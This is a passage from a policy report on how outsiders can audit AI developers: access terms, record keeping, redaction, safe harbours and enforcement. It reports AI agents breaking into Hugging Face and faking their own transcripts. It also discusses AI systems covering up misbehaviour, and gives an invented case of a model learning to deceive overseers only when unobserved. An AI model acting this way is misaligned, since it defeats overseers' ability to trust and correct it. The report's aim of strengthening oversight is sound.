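Public testing also starts too late for some risks. The main model in the Hugging Face attack was unreleased, so no outsider could have tested it beforehand. Some models are never fully released, and a government can suspend one after release. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) reports that Anthropic released Fable 5, a safeguarded successor to its Mythos system, in June, and that the US Commerce Department ordered it suspended within days on national security grounds.

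### Models that anyone can download

Some developers publish a model's weights, or parameters. Anyone with enough computing power can then run the model privately, inspect its activations and fine-tune it. The developer can't switch off copies people have already downloaded. This is the only form of white-box access that needs no further cooperation from the company.

It covers only the models that companies choose to publish. In July 2025 Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Supporting External Safety Research* (2025) found that DeepSeek, Meta and Zhipu AI had published the weights of their best models, while Google and xAI had done so only for lesser ones. It listed no published weights for OpenAI or Anthropic. (OpenAI published some the following month, though not those of its strongest model.)

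Auditors can still learn something about closed models by studying open ones. Casper and colleagues describe attacks that researchers developed on an open model and then used successfully against GPT-4 and Claude 2. Tom's Hardware cites a Mozilla estimate that the best open models trailed the leading closed American ones by just over four months in September 2026. A skill found in an open model therefore suggests that closed ones may have it too. But a fault that comes from one company's training methods may not appear in other companies' models. Published weights also don't include the training records, so an auditor who finds that an open model deceives people may be unable to establish which part of its training caused this.

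### Leaks, victims and suppliers

Leaked documents can reveal what a company's managers knew, which no test can. Frances Haugen copied thousands of pages of internal documents before she left Facebook in 2021, and gave them to regulators and the Wall Street Journal. They included the company's own research on how Instagram affected teenage girls' feelings about their bodies. Facebook replied that the coverage had picked out the worst parts, which outsiders could not easily check because they hadn't seen the rest. The same difficulty arises when a company selects the evidence, except that a leaker has reason to choose the most damaging pages.

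Auditors can't plan an audit around leaks, and silence from employees is weak evidence that nothing is wrong. Some employees have signed agreements not to criticise their employer, and the Future of Life Institute's 2026 index faulted Meta for actively enforcing one. A California law in force since January 2026 gives special protection to AI staff who report catastrophic risks, but only if their job involves assessing or managing such risks.

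Victims of an incident hold better evidence because they own it. Hugging Face disclosed the July break-in on 16 July, and OpenAI found only on 20 July that its own agents had probably been responsible, according to the company's technical report. A victim's server logs can show that an intrusion happened, when it happened and what the intruder touched. They may also expose false records elsewhere. The outside investigators found that some of OpenAI's agents had faked entries in their own transcripts, and a log on someone else's machine would show whether a command had run there. But Hugging Face's logs couldn't contain the agents' private reasoning or the messages they posted on a board inside OpenAI.

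Suppliers and business partners can also provide decisive evidence, as the two Philippine banks did in the Wirecard case. An AI developer's cloud provider knows how many chips the developer rented and for how long, which would help an auditor check a claim about the size of a training run. But the provider will probably treat this as confidential customer information, so an auditor may need the developer's permission to see it.

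### Earthquake stations and satellites

States can't block some forms of monitoring. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty has a worldwide network of stations that detect underground explosions and sample the air for radioactive gas. North Korea never agreed to the treaty, but the stations still detect its tests because they are in other countries.

Even with this network, experts can answer only some questions. Stations detected the shock from North Korea's first test in 2006, and about two weeks later one in Canada picked up traces of radioactive xenon. The shock in 2009 was much stronger, but no station found any radioactive gas. Experts were still almost certain that the explosion was nuclear, because secretly assembling enough ordinary explosive would have been very difficult. A Japanese station detected xenon 55 days after the 2013 test, too late for scientists to tell whether the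 bomb had used plutonium or uranium. The difference mattered because North Korea had revealed a uranium enrichment plant in 2010. The treaty would allow inspectors to visit the site of a suspected test, but it has not entered into force.

Satellite pictures have a similar limit, as those of the Isfahan tunnels showed. A picture of a data centre helps an analyst estimate how much electricity the site can use, but it doesn't show whether the machines are answering customers' questions or training a new model, let alone what that model is learning.

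### How social media companies shut out researchers

A technology company can close the account an outside researcher uses to study it, whereas North Korea could not stop a seismometer in Japan from recording its nuclear tests. Social media companies have closed the accounts of researchers who thought they were working independently, or cut off their access in similar ways.

In 2020 researchers at New York University's Ad Observatory asked volunteers to install a browser extension that recorded the political advertisements they saw on Facebook. Bloomberg's *Facebook Disables Accounts Tied to NYU Research Project* (2021) reported that on 3 August 2021 Facebook disabled the researchers' personal accounts and cut off their access to its data tools. The volunteers had agreed to share what they saw, but the researchers still depended on Facebook for the rest of their data. According to Flux (2021),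 the project said that more than two dozen other researchers and journalists who used its data also lost access.

Facebook said the extension evaded its detection systems and scraped usernames and profile links, according to Rappler's *Facebook disables New York University accounts studying political ads on platform*. It also linked its decision to a privacy settlement with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency. Two days later Samuel Levine, a senior FTC official, wrote to Mark Zuckerberg that this was inaccurate. A letter from the Office of Senator Mark Warner (2021) quotes Levine as explaining that the settlement did not stop Facebook from making exceptions for good-faith research in the public interest.

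Laura Edelson, one of the researchers, said Facebook cut off the team's access hours after they told the company they were studying disinformation about the attack on the US Capitol. The timing looks suspicious, but it doesn't prove motive, because Facebook had already demanded that the project stop using the extension shortly before the 2020 election.

Twitter restricted researchers' access to its data without accusing them of anything. In February 2023, a few months after Elon Musk bought the company, it announced that it would end free access to its application programming interface (API), a tool for downloading posts in bulk. Researchers had been able to collect about 10 million posts a month, according to The Japan Times (2023). Nieman Lab reported that a new $100 plan allowed only 10,000 posts, and that plans big enough for serious research started at $42,000 a month.

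That September, the Coalition for Independent Technology Research, a group that defends such work, surveyed 167 academic and civil society researchers, who reported cancelling, suspending or changing more than 100 studies. According to notes on snurb.info from a conference talk, apparently about the same survey, about 60% of projects were stalled, cancelled or relocated. These numbers probably aren't typical of all Twitter research, since people whose work had suffered had more reason to answer. They also include studies that continued in another form. Still, some of the lost work mattered to regulators. Sheila Dang reported that several stalled or cancelled studies were about disinformation on the platform, which the European Union was investigating at the time.

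Meta closed CrowdTangle on 14 August 2024, less than three months before the US presidential election. Journalists and researchers had used the tool to follow how public posts spread on Facebook and Instagram. A centre at the University of Michigan vets applicants for its replacement, the Meta Content Library. That is better than having Meta vet them, but the new tool excluded most news organisations. Meta could make this change because nobody outside the company had a right to use CrowdTangle.

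### Europe's right to platform data

The European Union has tried to turn these permissions into rights. Article 40 of its Digital Services Act covers online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. They must let qualifying researchers study publicly visible data without undue delay if the research concerns serious risks to society, such as election manipulation.

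Since October 2025 researchers have also been able to request non-public data. They apply to a national regulator, which checks their independence, funding and data security and then sends the request to the platform. The platform can object within 15 days if it doesn't have the data or if sharing it would endanger security or trade secrets. A platform that objects must propose another way to meet the request, and the regulator decides. OpenAI's terms with Apollo allow it to withhold information on similar grounds, but OpenAI itself decides whether its objection is valid.

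Companies have resisted the simpler duty on public data. Tech Policy Press describes a request that X (formerly Twitter) rejected after demanding more documents than the law requires. On 5 December 2025 the European Commission fined X €120 million for three breaches of the Act, one of which concerned researchers' access to public data. It found that X's terms barred eligible researchers from collecting public data independently, for example with automated tools, and that its application process created unnecessary barriers. Six weeks earlier the Commission had preliminarily found that Meta and TikTok also made access too hard.

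The decision against X came almost two years after the Commission opened its case, too late to help an election study that needed data in 2024. A right of this kind can help future researchers a good deal, but it does little for someone who needs evidence this month. The Act concerns platforms and search engines, while the EU's powers over AI developers come from a separate law.

### Legal protection for people who test AI models

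AI researchers who use ordinary accounts face the same danger. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) reported that companies' terms banned many common safety tests, such as attempts to get round a model's safeguards, and that OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney had each suspended accounts during public interest research. One co-author, an artist, had shown that the image generator Midjourney reproduced copyrighted work, and he repeatedly lost his account without warning. The paper withheld the details of most other cases to protect the researchers, so readers cannot check how often this happened or whether some suspensions were justified. It also said that OpenAI's enforcement was often lax, and that many researchers preferred Meta's Llama models because they could download and test them without an account that could be suspended.

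Their remedy is a safe harbour, which is a promise not to punish people who follow agreed rules. It has two parts:

- **Legal protection.** The company promises not to sue researchers who act in good faith, report flaws promptly and usually wait 90 days before publishing details that could help attackers. This matters in the United States because companies can bring civil claims under laws against hacking and against bypassing copy protection.
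- **Technical protection.** The company tries not to suspend their accounts, and offers an appeal when it does. Universities or other trusted bodies could approve researchers in advance.

One objection is that criminals would claim to be researchers. Longpre and colleagues answer that the protection depends on what people did, which a court can examine afterwards, so a criminal who never reported a flaw would not be protected. They also insist that the company must not be the sole judge of good faith, as Meta and Anthropic then were under their policies for security research.

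In March 2024, more than 350 people signed an open letter supporting the proposal. OpenAI extended its safe harbour to "academic model safety research" after seeing a draft, though the scope remained unclear. According to Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025), none of the seven developers in the study offered comprehensive protection. Some companies give researchers free use of their models, but the Future of Life Institute noted in 2025 that OpenAI's and Anthropic's programmes still applied the standard usage policies.

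In January 2026 HackerOne, which runs programmes that pay people to find security flaws, published a standard safe harbour for AI research. Companies that adopt it promise not to sue researchers, to waive some of their terms of service, and to support researchers if someone else sues them. HackerOne (2026) names Anthropic as a customer, but its announcement named no company that had adopted the new terms. CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic have generally kept tighter control of their own programmes. Anthropic asks researchers to notify it before they disclose a flaw, although it says it supports their right to publish.

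OpenAI's public adoption therefore seems partial, and the other leading developers mainly protect traditional security work. A company could also withdraw a voluntary safe harbour for future tests. In October 2026 a security researcher known as log4j said OpenAI had disabled their ChatGPT account for "Cyber Abuse" after they wrote about taking control of a Samsung television. They denied using ChatGPT to look for the flaw. By 28 October OpenAI had not confirmed what triggered the decision, according to Kiến Thức's *ChatGPT, Gemini và Claude có thể khóa tài khoản vì lý do*, so it is unclear whether the decision was a mistake.

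### Which questions outsiders can answer

| Question | Best outside evidence | Can it settle the question? |
|---|---|---|
| Will the public product help with a particular crime? | Tests through an ordinary account | Yes, if one test succeeds; clean results prove much less |
| Does it treat groups of users differently? | Many paired tests | Often, for the situations tested |
| Does the model have skills that it hides? | Published weights, if they exist | Partly; for a closed model, rarely |
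| Did an agent break into another company? | The victim's logs | Usually, though not always who ran the agent |
| Did training reward deception? | Leaked training records | Seldom |
| Did the company follow its own safety procedures? | Leaks and staff testimony | Sometimes a breach, almost never full compliance |
| Is an unreleased model safe? | Almost none until something goes wrong | No |

An outsider can often prove that a company has a problem but can rarely show that it doesn't. Companies that want credit for being safe therefore have a reason to offer access, though critics looking for faults may not need it. Critics are more likely to need access to find faults in training and internal use, which leave little trace outside the company until they cause harm.

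Outside evidence can also help auditors decide what to ask for, as satellite photographs did before the 1993 request to inspect two sites in North Korea. An AI auditor with a victim's logs could ask for a particular agent's transcripts from a particular night. If the company had never agreed to provide them, it could refuse without breaking any promise.

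## Which access terms need to be fixed in advance?

An auditor that knows which transcripts it needs may still not get them unless the company agreed beforehand to provide them. Evaluators, researchers and AI developers have all published ideas about what such an agreement should contain. They agree that auditors should see much more than the public does, but differ mainly over who decides how much more.

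### Where the proposals agree and differ

In September 2026 more than 100 people signed the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators*. Some of them work for METR, Transluce or SecureBio, which would do the evaluating, though they signed in a personal capacity. The signatories asked companies to give embedded evaluators the same access as highly privileged employees, except to data that belongs to customers and other third parties, and to let them talk candidly with staff one-on-one. Evaluators would publish their findings and evidence after a time-limited redaction process, and companies could not retaliate against them for unflattering conclusions.

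The Forum's general standard for outside evaluations, AEF-1, also requires "sufficient technical access to assess the specific system characteristics being evaluated", according to Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*. That wording fits almost any audit, but an auditor and a company could argue for weeks about what is sufficient. Matching an employee's account is a clearer standard, because the company can look up what the employee can open. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026), a paper from the research group GovAI, similarly proposes giving evaluators the same access as the company's own risk-assessment team or the team responsible for the system they are testing.

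Evaluators also want to be able to tell readers what they did not see. In its October proposal, METR asks for private staff interviews, timely publication, and openness about redactions and limits on access, according to CNA's summary. Apollo Research has a published norm against accepting work that would misrepresent its results.

Brundage and colleagues grade audits by how much confidence they deserve instead of setting one minimum. AAL-1 matches the best current practice, and they recommend it as a baseline for advanced AI. At AAL-2, their near-term goal for the leading companies, auditors see more private information and rely less on the company's statements. At AAL-4, auditors could rule out serious deception by the company, but Brundage and colleagues consider AAL-3 and AAL-4 audits infeasible for now.

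Charnock and colleagues sort access into three levels. AL1 means black-box access and minimal information about the model. AL2 adds a limited view of the model's internals, and AL3 means white-box access with comprehensive information. They wanted to clarify the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which asks companies that sign it to give evaluators "appropriate" access without defining this in practical terms.

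An access level is a better contract term than an assurance level. If a company promises AL3, the auditor can check at the start of the audit whether it has that access. Nobody can promise AAL-2 in the same way, because the confidence an audit deserves depends partly on how the work goes.

The developers' own position leaves more of the terms to the developer. *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), published by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes how its member companies use outside assessors "where appropriate", at times and depths suited to the model, the risk and the assessor's qualifications. It presents these as current practices, not prescribed standards. OpenAI's November agreements fit this pattern, since each assessor got its own terms in addition to the common protocols.

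The Evaluator Forum's letter is the most demanding of these on access, yet its five conditions do not mention response times or record keeping, and they cover early termination only indirectly, through the ban on retaliation. Continued access can depend on such details. For example, New START's inspections never resumed after the pandemic, partly because the treaty set no date for restarting them.

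### Questions instead of document lists

If the company lists the documents an auditor can see, it may leave out the most important one, accidentally or deliberately. An agreement can avoid this by defining the scope as a question, such as whether training rewarded deception, and letting the auditor see whatever it reasonably needs to answer it. METR took this approach in July 2026, when it set out the questions an outside investigation of an incident should answer and then considered what access this might require.

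A list of access terms can also become outdated. One written in early 2023 would probably have covered the model and its test results, but Apollo Research now wants assessors to see training records too. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, worries that talk of "verifying" and "auditing" is premature. She argues that companies don't make structured safety claims that anyone could cleanly verify, and that there are no settled methods for measuring whether powerful AI might try to undermine human control. If she is right, a detailed standard written in 2026 could set the wrong terms. It could also limit access, because a company that has delivered everything on the list can treat any further request as optional.

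A clause that defines access by purpose works better for new kinds of records than a fixed list, because it covers any record that bears on the audit question. But "reasonably needs" is vague and the parties may disagree about what it covers, so they can attach a list of examples that the auditor is certain to get and state that the list is a minimum.

The auditor and the company can set review dates, perhaps every six months and whenever the company starts training a new flagship model. Brundage and colleagues want audit findings to lapse automatically once their assumptions stop being true, and the list of examples could work the same way. The old terms should continue until both sides accept new ones, so that the company can't use the review to escape the agreement.

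A question can also be too narrow. If an auditor may only ask whether a model deceived its overseers in September, it has no right to see the logs from August. If the auditor finds signs of a serious risk outside the question, the agreement should let it investigate at least far enough to decide whether to report them.

### Deadlines and records

A company can limit an audit by answering slowly. A six-week audit has 30 working days. If the company takes ten working days to answer each request, and each answer prompts the next question, the auditor gets three rounds of questions. A deadline of three working days per request would allow ten rounds.

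Some requests take longer, as OpenAI found when the Hugging Face investigators asked for broader data. The rule could require the company to provide the records, refuse with a reason, or give a delivery date within three days. If each day of delay after that adds a day to the audit, the company gains nothing by being slow. Charnock and colleagues treat time as part of access for a similar reason. They note that Apollo and Britain's AI Security Institute had less than a week to evaluate Claude Sonnet 4.5.

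Fast answers don't help auditors if the records no longer exist, so the agreement should require the company to keep them from the day it signs. These records should include checkpoints, training transcripts, scoring programs and notes of changes to training. The company should have to keep records of an incident from the time it learns of the incident. The agreement should also bar the company from recording less than it did at signing, since that would otherwise be the easiest way to avoid these requirements.

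The cost of storing checkpoints is probably not a serious obstacle. A model with a trillion parameters at two bytes each takes up two terabytes, so 200 checkpoints need 400 terabytes. At about $20 a terabyte per month, a typical cloud price, that is $8,000 a month. Keeping the extra files needed to resume training would multiply the cost several times, but it would still be tiny compared with the cost of training. Theft is a stronger objection, and a reason to encrypt the checkpoints and keep them offline.

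AI agents may also tamper with the records. In October 2026, METR warned that AI systems could cover up their misbehaviour and argued that companies should treat the tools that record it as critical to security. The agreement should therefore require a copy of the records that neither the agents nor the staff under review can alter.

### Private conversations with staff

Suppose a company's written procedure requires two engineers to review every alarm from its monitoring system, but the second engineer approves the first one's decision without reading it. The sign-off records look perfect, so the auditor will probably discover this only by watching the work or talking to somebody who does it. That person is unlikely to speak freely if a manager is in the room or the company will find out about the conversation.

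The agreement should therefore let the auditor choose which staff to interview, meet them alone and keep their names confidential. Companies worry that engineers will reveal trade secrets in these meetings, but the auditor is bound to confidentiality, and the company can still ask it to remove secrets from the report. This protects secrets with much less damage to the evidence than restricting who may speak. If the company wants to exclude a few people, for example because they work on an unrelated government project, it can name them and give the reason.

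Auditors and developers also need to agree early on how auditors may use what staff say, since it isn't clear how precisely Apollo may describe a statement that OpenAI declines to confirm. A workable rule would let an auditor name the statement's subject and the finding it affects, such as "whether monitoring ran continuously in October".

### Protecting secrets during an inspection

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives two reasons for not publishing everything relevant to safety: some information could help malicious actors, and some, such as details of computing power or training, is commercially sensitive. Evaluators can also be hacked. METR (2026) disclosed the theft of its access key and a failed attempt in May to reach internal data through an entry point it had exposed by mistake.

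States had a similar problem when they negotiated the Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1997, because chemical factories hold trade secrets and military bases hold more sensitive ones. The treaty nevertheless lets any member ask the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons to inspect any site in another member's territory. The treaty fixes the timetable and the inspected state can't refuse, although three quarters of the organisation's executive council can stop a request that is frivolous or abusive.

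| Step in a challenge inspection | Time limit |
|---|---|
| The organisation notifies the state | At least 12 hours before inspectors reach the country |
| The state starts recording all vehicles leaving the site | Within 12 hours of their arrival |
| Inspectors enter the site | Within 108 hours of their arrival |
| The inspection ends | After 84 hours, unless the state agrees to more |

Inside the site, the two sides negotiate managed access. The state may remove sensitive papers, cover equipment and log off computers. It may limit sample analysis to checking for chemicals covered by the treaty, and it may ask inspectors to choose some buildings at random instead of seeing them all. If it gives less than full access, it must make every reasonable effort to clear up the suspicion in another way. This duty is probably the most useful part for AI audits, because a refusal then leads to a search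 for other evidence.

An AI company could limit what an auditor sees by redacting the column of a training log that shows how much computing power it used, or by letting the auditor run tests on the company's machines and take away only the scores. It could also provide only a random sample of the evidence, as long as the auditor draws the sample and it is big enough. Suppose ten of 200 training datasets reward deception. A random sample of 20 would include at least one of the ten about 66% of the time, and a sample of 40 about 90% of the time. The agreement should set the minimum sample size, because a company that can reduce it later can make the check nearly worthless.

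The Chemical Weapons Convention's inspection timetable suits AI audits less well. A state has about five days between being warned and letting inspectors in, which is rarely enough to remove every chemical trace from a factory, but a company can delete a log in seconds. An AI auditor can wait a few days to see the records as long as the company has to preserve them immediately. The treaty's procedure is also largely untested. No member asked for a challenge inspection in the treaty's first 25 years, so nobody knows how well managed access would work against a state that was hiding weapons.

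Security specialists have begun to work out equivalent protections for AI. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) draws on workshops and consultations with 39 experts, and Google supported the project. It lists seven risks, including theft of the model, accidental exposure, stolen login details and access that outlasts the audit, and rates them for six kinds of access, from simple queries to training data and computing infrastructure. The ratings help a company choose protections for the specific access it is giving, when it might otherwise refuse all access.

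Hurel and colleagues base their protections on established security principles, such as giving people only the access their task requires, limiting how long that access lasts and assuming that a breach will happen. They assign each measure to the developer, the evaluator or both. As an evaluator, METR (2026) describes using codenames for unreleased models and separate private copies of its code for each evaluation.

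Charnock and colleagues suggest accounts that shut off automatically, records of who opened which file, and rooms where evaluators read documents on site. They also explain that limited access isn't automatically safe, because some interfaces show the probabilities a model assigns to possible next words, and an evaluator can use these to work out parts of the model's design.

These measures answer most of the security objection, but a company can also use them to narrow an audit. If the company decides what an auditor "needs to know", it controls the audit's scope. The auditor should be able to establish the need by showing how a record is relevant to the agreed question, and the company should then decide only how to give access to it safely.

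### Recording refusals and limiting early termination

A log of refused requests would have made the December dispute between Apollo and OpenAI easier to follow. Each entry needs the date of the request, the question it was meant to answer, the company's response and reason, any substitute it offered, and the effect on the findings. According to the terms thezvi quotes, Apollo's reports will list questions it couldn't assess. That is useful, but readers also need to know whether Apollo ran out of time or OpenAI refused.

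The log should include delays and any requests the auditor dropped because similar ones had failed. Without the dropped requests, it could show a false improvement, as the monitors' count in Ukraine did. Auditors could abuse the log by making hundreds of trivial requests, so it helps if the company can add a short reply to each entry.

A company may want to end an audit if it expects unfavorable findings. The agreement can limit this by listing the grounds for termination, such as a serious leak by the auditor, and requiring a month's notice for termination on any other grounds. If the audit ends early, the auditor should be free to publish what it has found so far, along with the log. The Evaluator Forum also wants evaluators to have protection from retaliatory lawsuits and funding they can count on even after an unwelcome conclusion. An auditor that needs the company's next contract to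 pay its staff may choose to stop early.

Companies reasonably insist on being able to act immediately if somebody steals an auditor's password. The access terms can let them suspend the affected account but require them to replace it within, say, two working days. Without that limit, a suspension could last until the audit ends. GovAI recommends continuous assessments with detailed public reports at least every quarter. This would also reduce the damage if an audit ended early, because the company could suppress at most a few months' findings.

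Strict terms like these may deter companies from signing, in which case the agreement would produce no evidence. It is unclear how serious this risk is. Anthropic accepted publication without a veto when no law required it, while OpenAI chose narrower terms two months after promising employee-like access. Few other companies have faced the choice in public.

The danger is smaller if the parties set an audit's scope separately from its procedure. A company new to such audits could limit one to a single question about a single model and still accept deadlines, record keeping and a refusal log. These require little of an honest company except staff time. Charnock and colleagues take that burden seriously and suggest that a dedicated contact person and common standards would reduce it by shortening negotiations.

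Common terms also make it harder for AI companies to shop for a lenient auditor, which is why Brundage and colleagues want them standardised. The terms work only if most auditors insist on them. When strict election observers declined to come to Russia in 2021, Russia could replace them with friendlier ones, and an AI company could do the same with auditors. A short list of firm terms that many auditors will defend is probably more useful than a long list that each auditor bargains away.

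### Publication and redaction

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is a good test of redaction rules, because the findings were sensitive and METR and Anthropic had agreed terms. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk freely, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to protect information that could speed up other developers. METR could disclose the redactions and whether its findings depended on the removed material. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, though it found some redactions hard to describe without revealing what they hid.

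CNA had reported in October that Anthropic could require only narrowly defined redactions, but METR wrote that in this assessment Anthropic could redact any non-public information. They may be describing different terms, but the gap is large because almost everything an embedded evaluator sees is non-public. A right to publish without approval protects the auditor's conclusion, but whether readers can check that conclusion depends on the grounds for redaction.

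Auditors should secure the right to report whether important evidence was missing or redacted before they know what they will have to report. Earlier in 2026, METR was able to state in its Frontier Risk Report that no redacted information was important to its conclusions, apart from cases the report noted. That statement is much more useful to readers than one saying that most of the best evidence is missing, but auditors should be free to publish whichever is true.

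Anthropic's reason for the redactions should be taken seriously. If a report explained exactly how a company had sped up its research, rivals could copy the method, and the report would increase the risk it was meant to assess. The Evaluator Forum would allow redactions to protect intellectual property, customers' information, privacy, security and public safety, but only where critical interests are at stake. The agreement can also set a deadline for requesting redactions and a date when they expire, since a figure that would help a rival today may be of no use to it in a year.

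Someone outside the company's management should still see the complete version. Brundage and colleagues suggest sending it to the board and, in some cases, to regulators. They would also let the company correct factual errors before publication, which is fair if there is a deadline. OpenAI and the Hugging Face investigators exchanged drafts for about three weeks.

### A sample clause and a refused request

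The following clause is invented and much shorter than a real contract would be.

The agreement should let the auditor see any record it reasonably needs to establish whether training rewarded Model A for deceiving its overseers. From the day of signing, the company must keep all checkpoints, logs, transcripts and scoring programs from that training. It must answer each request within five working days, and may refuse only to protect customer data, privileged legal advice or the security of its systems. If it refuses, it must name the ground and, within five more working days, offer another way to answer the same question. The auditor must log every request and answer, and may publish what the company refused, on what ground, and how this affects the findings. The company may not redact that statement.

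The auditor gives the finished model 400 test tasks, and it deceives its overseers in one of them. The auditor then gives the same tasks to earlier checkpoints. The model deceives in 36 tasks (9%) at checkpoint 23, but in only two (0.5%) at checkpoint 28. The drop may mean that the company removed whatever was rewarding deception, or that the model learned to deceive only when it did not expect to be caught. The auditor asks for the logs of checkpoints 18 to 30, which record what training the model received at each stage.

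On the fifth working day the company provides nine of the 13 logs. It withholds the logs for checkpoints 24 to 27 on security grounds, saying they describe a flaw in its monitoring software that it hasn't yet repaired. This may well be true. On the tenth day it instead offers a summary in which its engineers explain that they replaced a faulty scoring program during those weeks.

The summary would settle the question if the auditor could check it. The auditor proposes to read the four logs on the company's premises with the description of the flaw covered up. The company replies that the flaw comes up on nearly every page. The auditor records the exchange and finishes its other work, and the published report includes this sentence:

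"Deception fell from 9% to 0.5% of test tasks between checkpoints 23 and 28. The auditor could not establish whether training had removed the deception or taught the model to hide it, because the company refused to show the logs for checkpoints 24 to 27, citing security. The company offered a summary, but the auditor could not check it."

Without the clause, the company could have withheld all 13 logs without giving a reason, or might not have kept the checkpoints. The report might then have included only the finished model's result, one deception in 400 tasks, which is accurate and sounds reassuring.

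The last sentence of the clause matters as much as the rest, because a company that could redact any non-public information could remove the percentages, the checkpoint numbers and any mention of its refusal. The company may still have good reason to remove the percentages, so a real contract might protect a plainer statement that the auditor could not answer the question because the company refused to share some training logs.

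### What to fix beforehand and what to leave open

The parties should fix in advance any access term that either of them might want to change once it sees where the audit is heading. They can leave open the choices that depend on what the auditor finds.

| Subject | Fix before the audit | Settle during the audit |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | The question, a minimum list of evidence, and the right to follow signs of serious risk | Which particular files to read |
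| Time | Response deadlines, total length, and extra days for delays | Dates of visits and interviews |
| Records | What the company must keep, and from when | Which records to copy or examine first |
| Staff | Private conversations, and the auditor's choice of whom to approach | The people and the topics |
| Secrets | Permitted grounds for refusal, minimum samples, and security rules | How to cover or summarise a particular item |
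| Refusals | The duty to offer a substitute, and the right to keep and publish a log | Whether a particular substitute is good enough |
| Ending early | Permitted grounds, notice, and the right to publish afterwards | Replacing a suspended account |
| Publication | Grounds and deadlines for redaction, and statements that the company can't remove | The wording of particular passages |

Some of the choices in the last column can still weaken an audit. A company could offer one poor substitute after another, or dispute the wording of every paragraph. The deadlines limit how long it can do this, and the auditor can publish the disagreement when the deadlines expire. Computing power is harder to classify. The Hugging Face investigators eventually processed ten times as much text per minute as on their first visit, an increase they could hardly have predicted. The agreement could set a minimum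 and require that any refusal to raise it be logged.

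## What stands behind an access right if the company refuses?

If the company in the invented example had refused to share any of the 13 training logs and offered nothing in their place, it would have clearly breached its agreement, and the auditor could have published the refusal. Whether anyone outside the company saw the logs would depend on who had the power to demand them and what consequences the company faced for refusing. In December 2026, almost every AI auditor had only a contract to rely on.

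### Suing on a contract

The auditor can ask a court for specific performance, an order that the company do what it agreed to do. British and American courts usually grant it only where money would be a poor substitute, which the auditor can easily argue when the logs exist nowhere else. But judges dislike supervising months of cooperation, so a demand for 13 named files has a better chance than a demand for "reasonable assistance". A full lawsuit can easily take a year, longer than any of OpenAI's pilots. A court can issue an interim order within weeks if the auditor shows that waiting would cause harm that money could not later repair. The company's plan to delete the logs would probably meet that test, but a delayed report might not.

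Damages are a weak threat, especially from an unpaid auditor such as Transluce, which could claim little beyond the cost of its staff's wasted time. The people who would have relied on the audit usually can't sue on a contract they didn't sign. The contract could set a fixed sum for the company to pay for each refusal, though a court may not enforce a sum far out of proportion to the interest it protects.

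Arbitration, in which the parties take their dispute to a private judge, can be faster. Under the International Chamber of Commerce's rules, an emergency arbitrator normally decides within 15 days of receiving the file. That would fit within Apollo's four months at OpenAI but take more than a third of Transluce's six weeks. Hearings are usually private, so a company could lose without the public knowing, unless the contract lets the auditor publish the result.

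A small nonprofit might not use any of these remedies. METR could probably afford a good lawyer, but many smaller groups couldn't. A developer that has just lost a lawsuit is also unlikely to invite the winner back, and other developers who notice the case might be reluctant to invite it too. The Hugging Face investigators admitted that the fear of discouraging future invitations had affected their judgement, even though they were only negotiating redactions.

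Litigation would also let the company demand the auditor's own files, including its notes of conversations with staff. Landymore reports in *OpenAI Representatives Are Going to Critics' Houses With Threats and Demands* that OpenAI subpoenaed at least seven nonprofits that had criticised it, as part of its legal fight with Elon Musk. Tyler Johnston, founder of one of them, The Midas Project, said that insurance brokers then refused to insure it because of the news coverage. Johnston is the only source for the brokers' reasons, and The Midas Project is a watchdog, not an auditor, but an auditor that sues a developer should expect similar demands.

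### Clauses that work without a court

A contract can instead set a consequence that takes effect automatically when the company misses a deadline. The simplest is a public notice in words that both sides approved at signing, such as "The company has not provided records that the auditor requested on 3 March." The company can't redact the notice because it has already accepted the wording. To stop the notice, the company has to sue, so the richer party bears the cost of going to court. The notice should report only that the records are late, because the cause may be innocent.

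The company could also deposit encrypted copies of its records with a neutral custodian as it creates them. If the company then refused a request, the custodian would let the auditor read the disputed files in a secure room, unless an arbitrator objected within ten days. Unlike a notice, this would give the auditor the evidence. It would also give thieves another place to attack, so companies would probably never agree to deposit the model itself, though they might deposit transcripts and scoring programs.

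A milder clause would bar the company from citing the audit in its advertising or safety reports while a request is overdue. This matters most before a product launch, when the auditor's name is most useful to the company.

These clauses make a refusal quick to discover, but publicity alone may not reverse one, as the OSCE's monitors found in eastern Ukraine.

### The White House accord

A public pledge has even less behind it than a contract. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), each company agrees to work with an "independent external auditor or evaluator", which is to make "independent assessments of whether the controls, monitoring, and detection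 are operating as intended".

That wording lets each company choose its auditor and decide what the auditor sees. A company could satisfy it by letting a consultant read a summary of its monitoring results. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord does not create a common government-appointed auditor or prescribe a testing method, although the companies will meet to develop standards. If the company refuses a request, the auditor can complain to the independent committee of the company's own board that it reports to, but the accord offers no further appeal.

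*White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), a summary by the law firm Crowell & Moring, describes the one-page accord as voluntary and notes that the president called the approach "self-policing". Trump also called the accord morally binding, according to Mascellino's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026). The signatories accepted that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations".

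A pledge can still have some legal force, because American consumer law forbids companies to deceive the public. If a signatory blocked an independent auditor's work and then advertised that the auditor had checked its controls, a regulator could sue over the advertisement. But it is hard to prove that a company broke a vague promise. Altman's pledge of "employee-like access" would be easier to test in court than anything in the accord, which is one reason a company's lawyers might prefer the accord's wording.

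### Europe gives the right to the regulator

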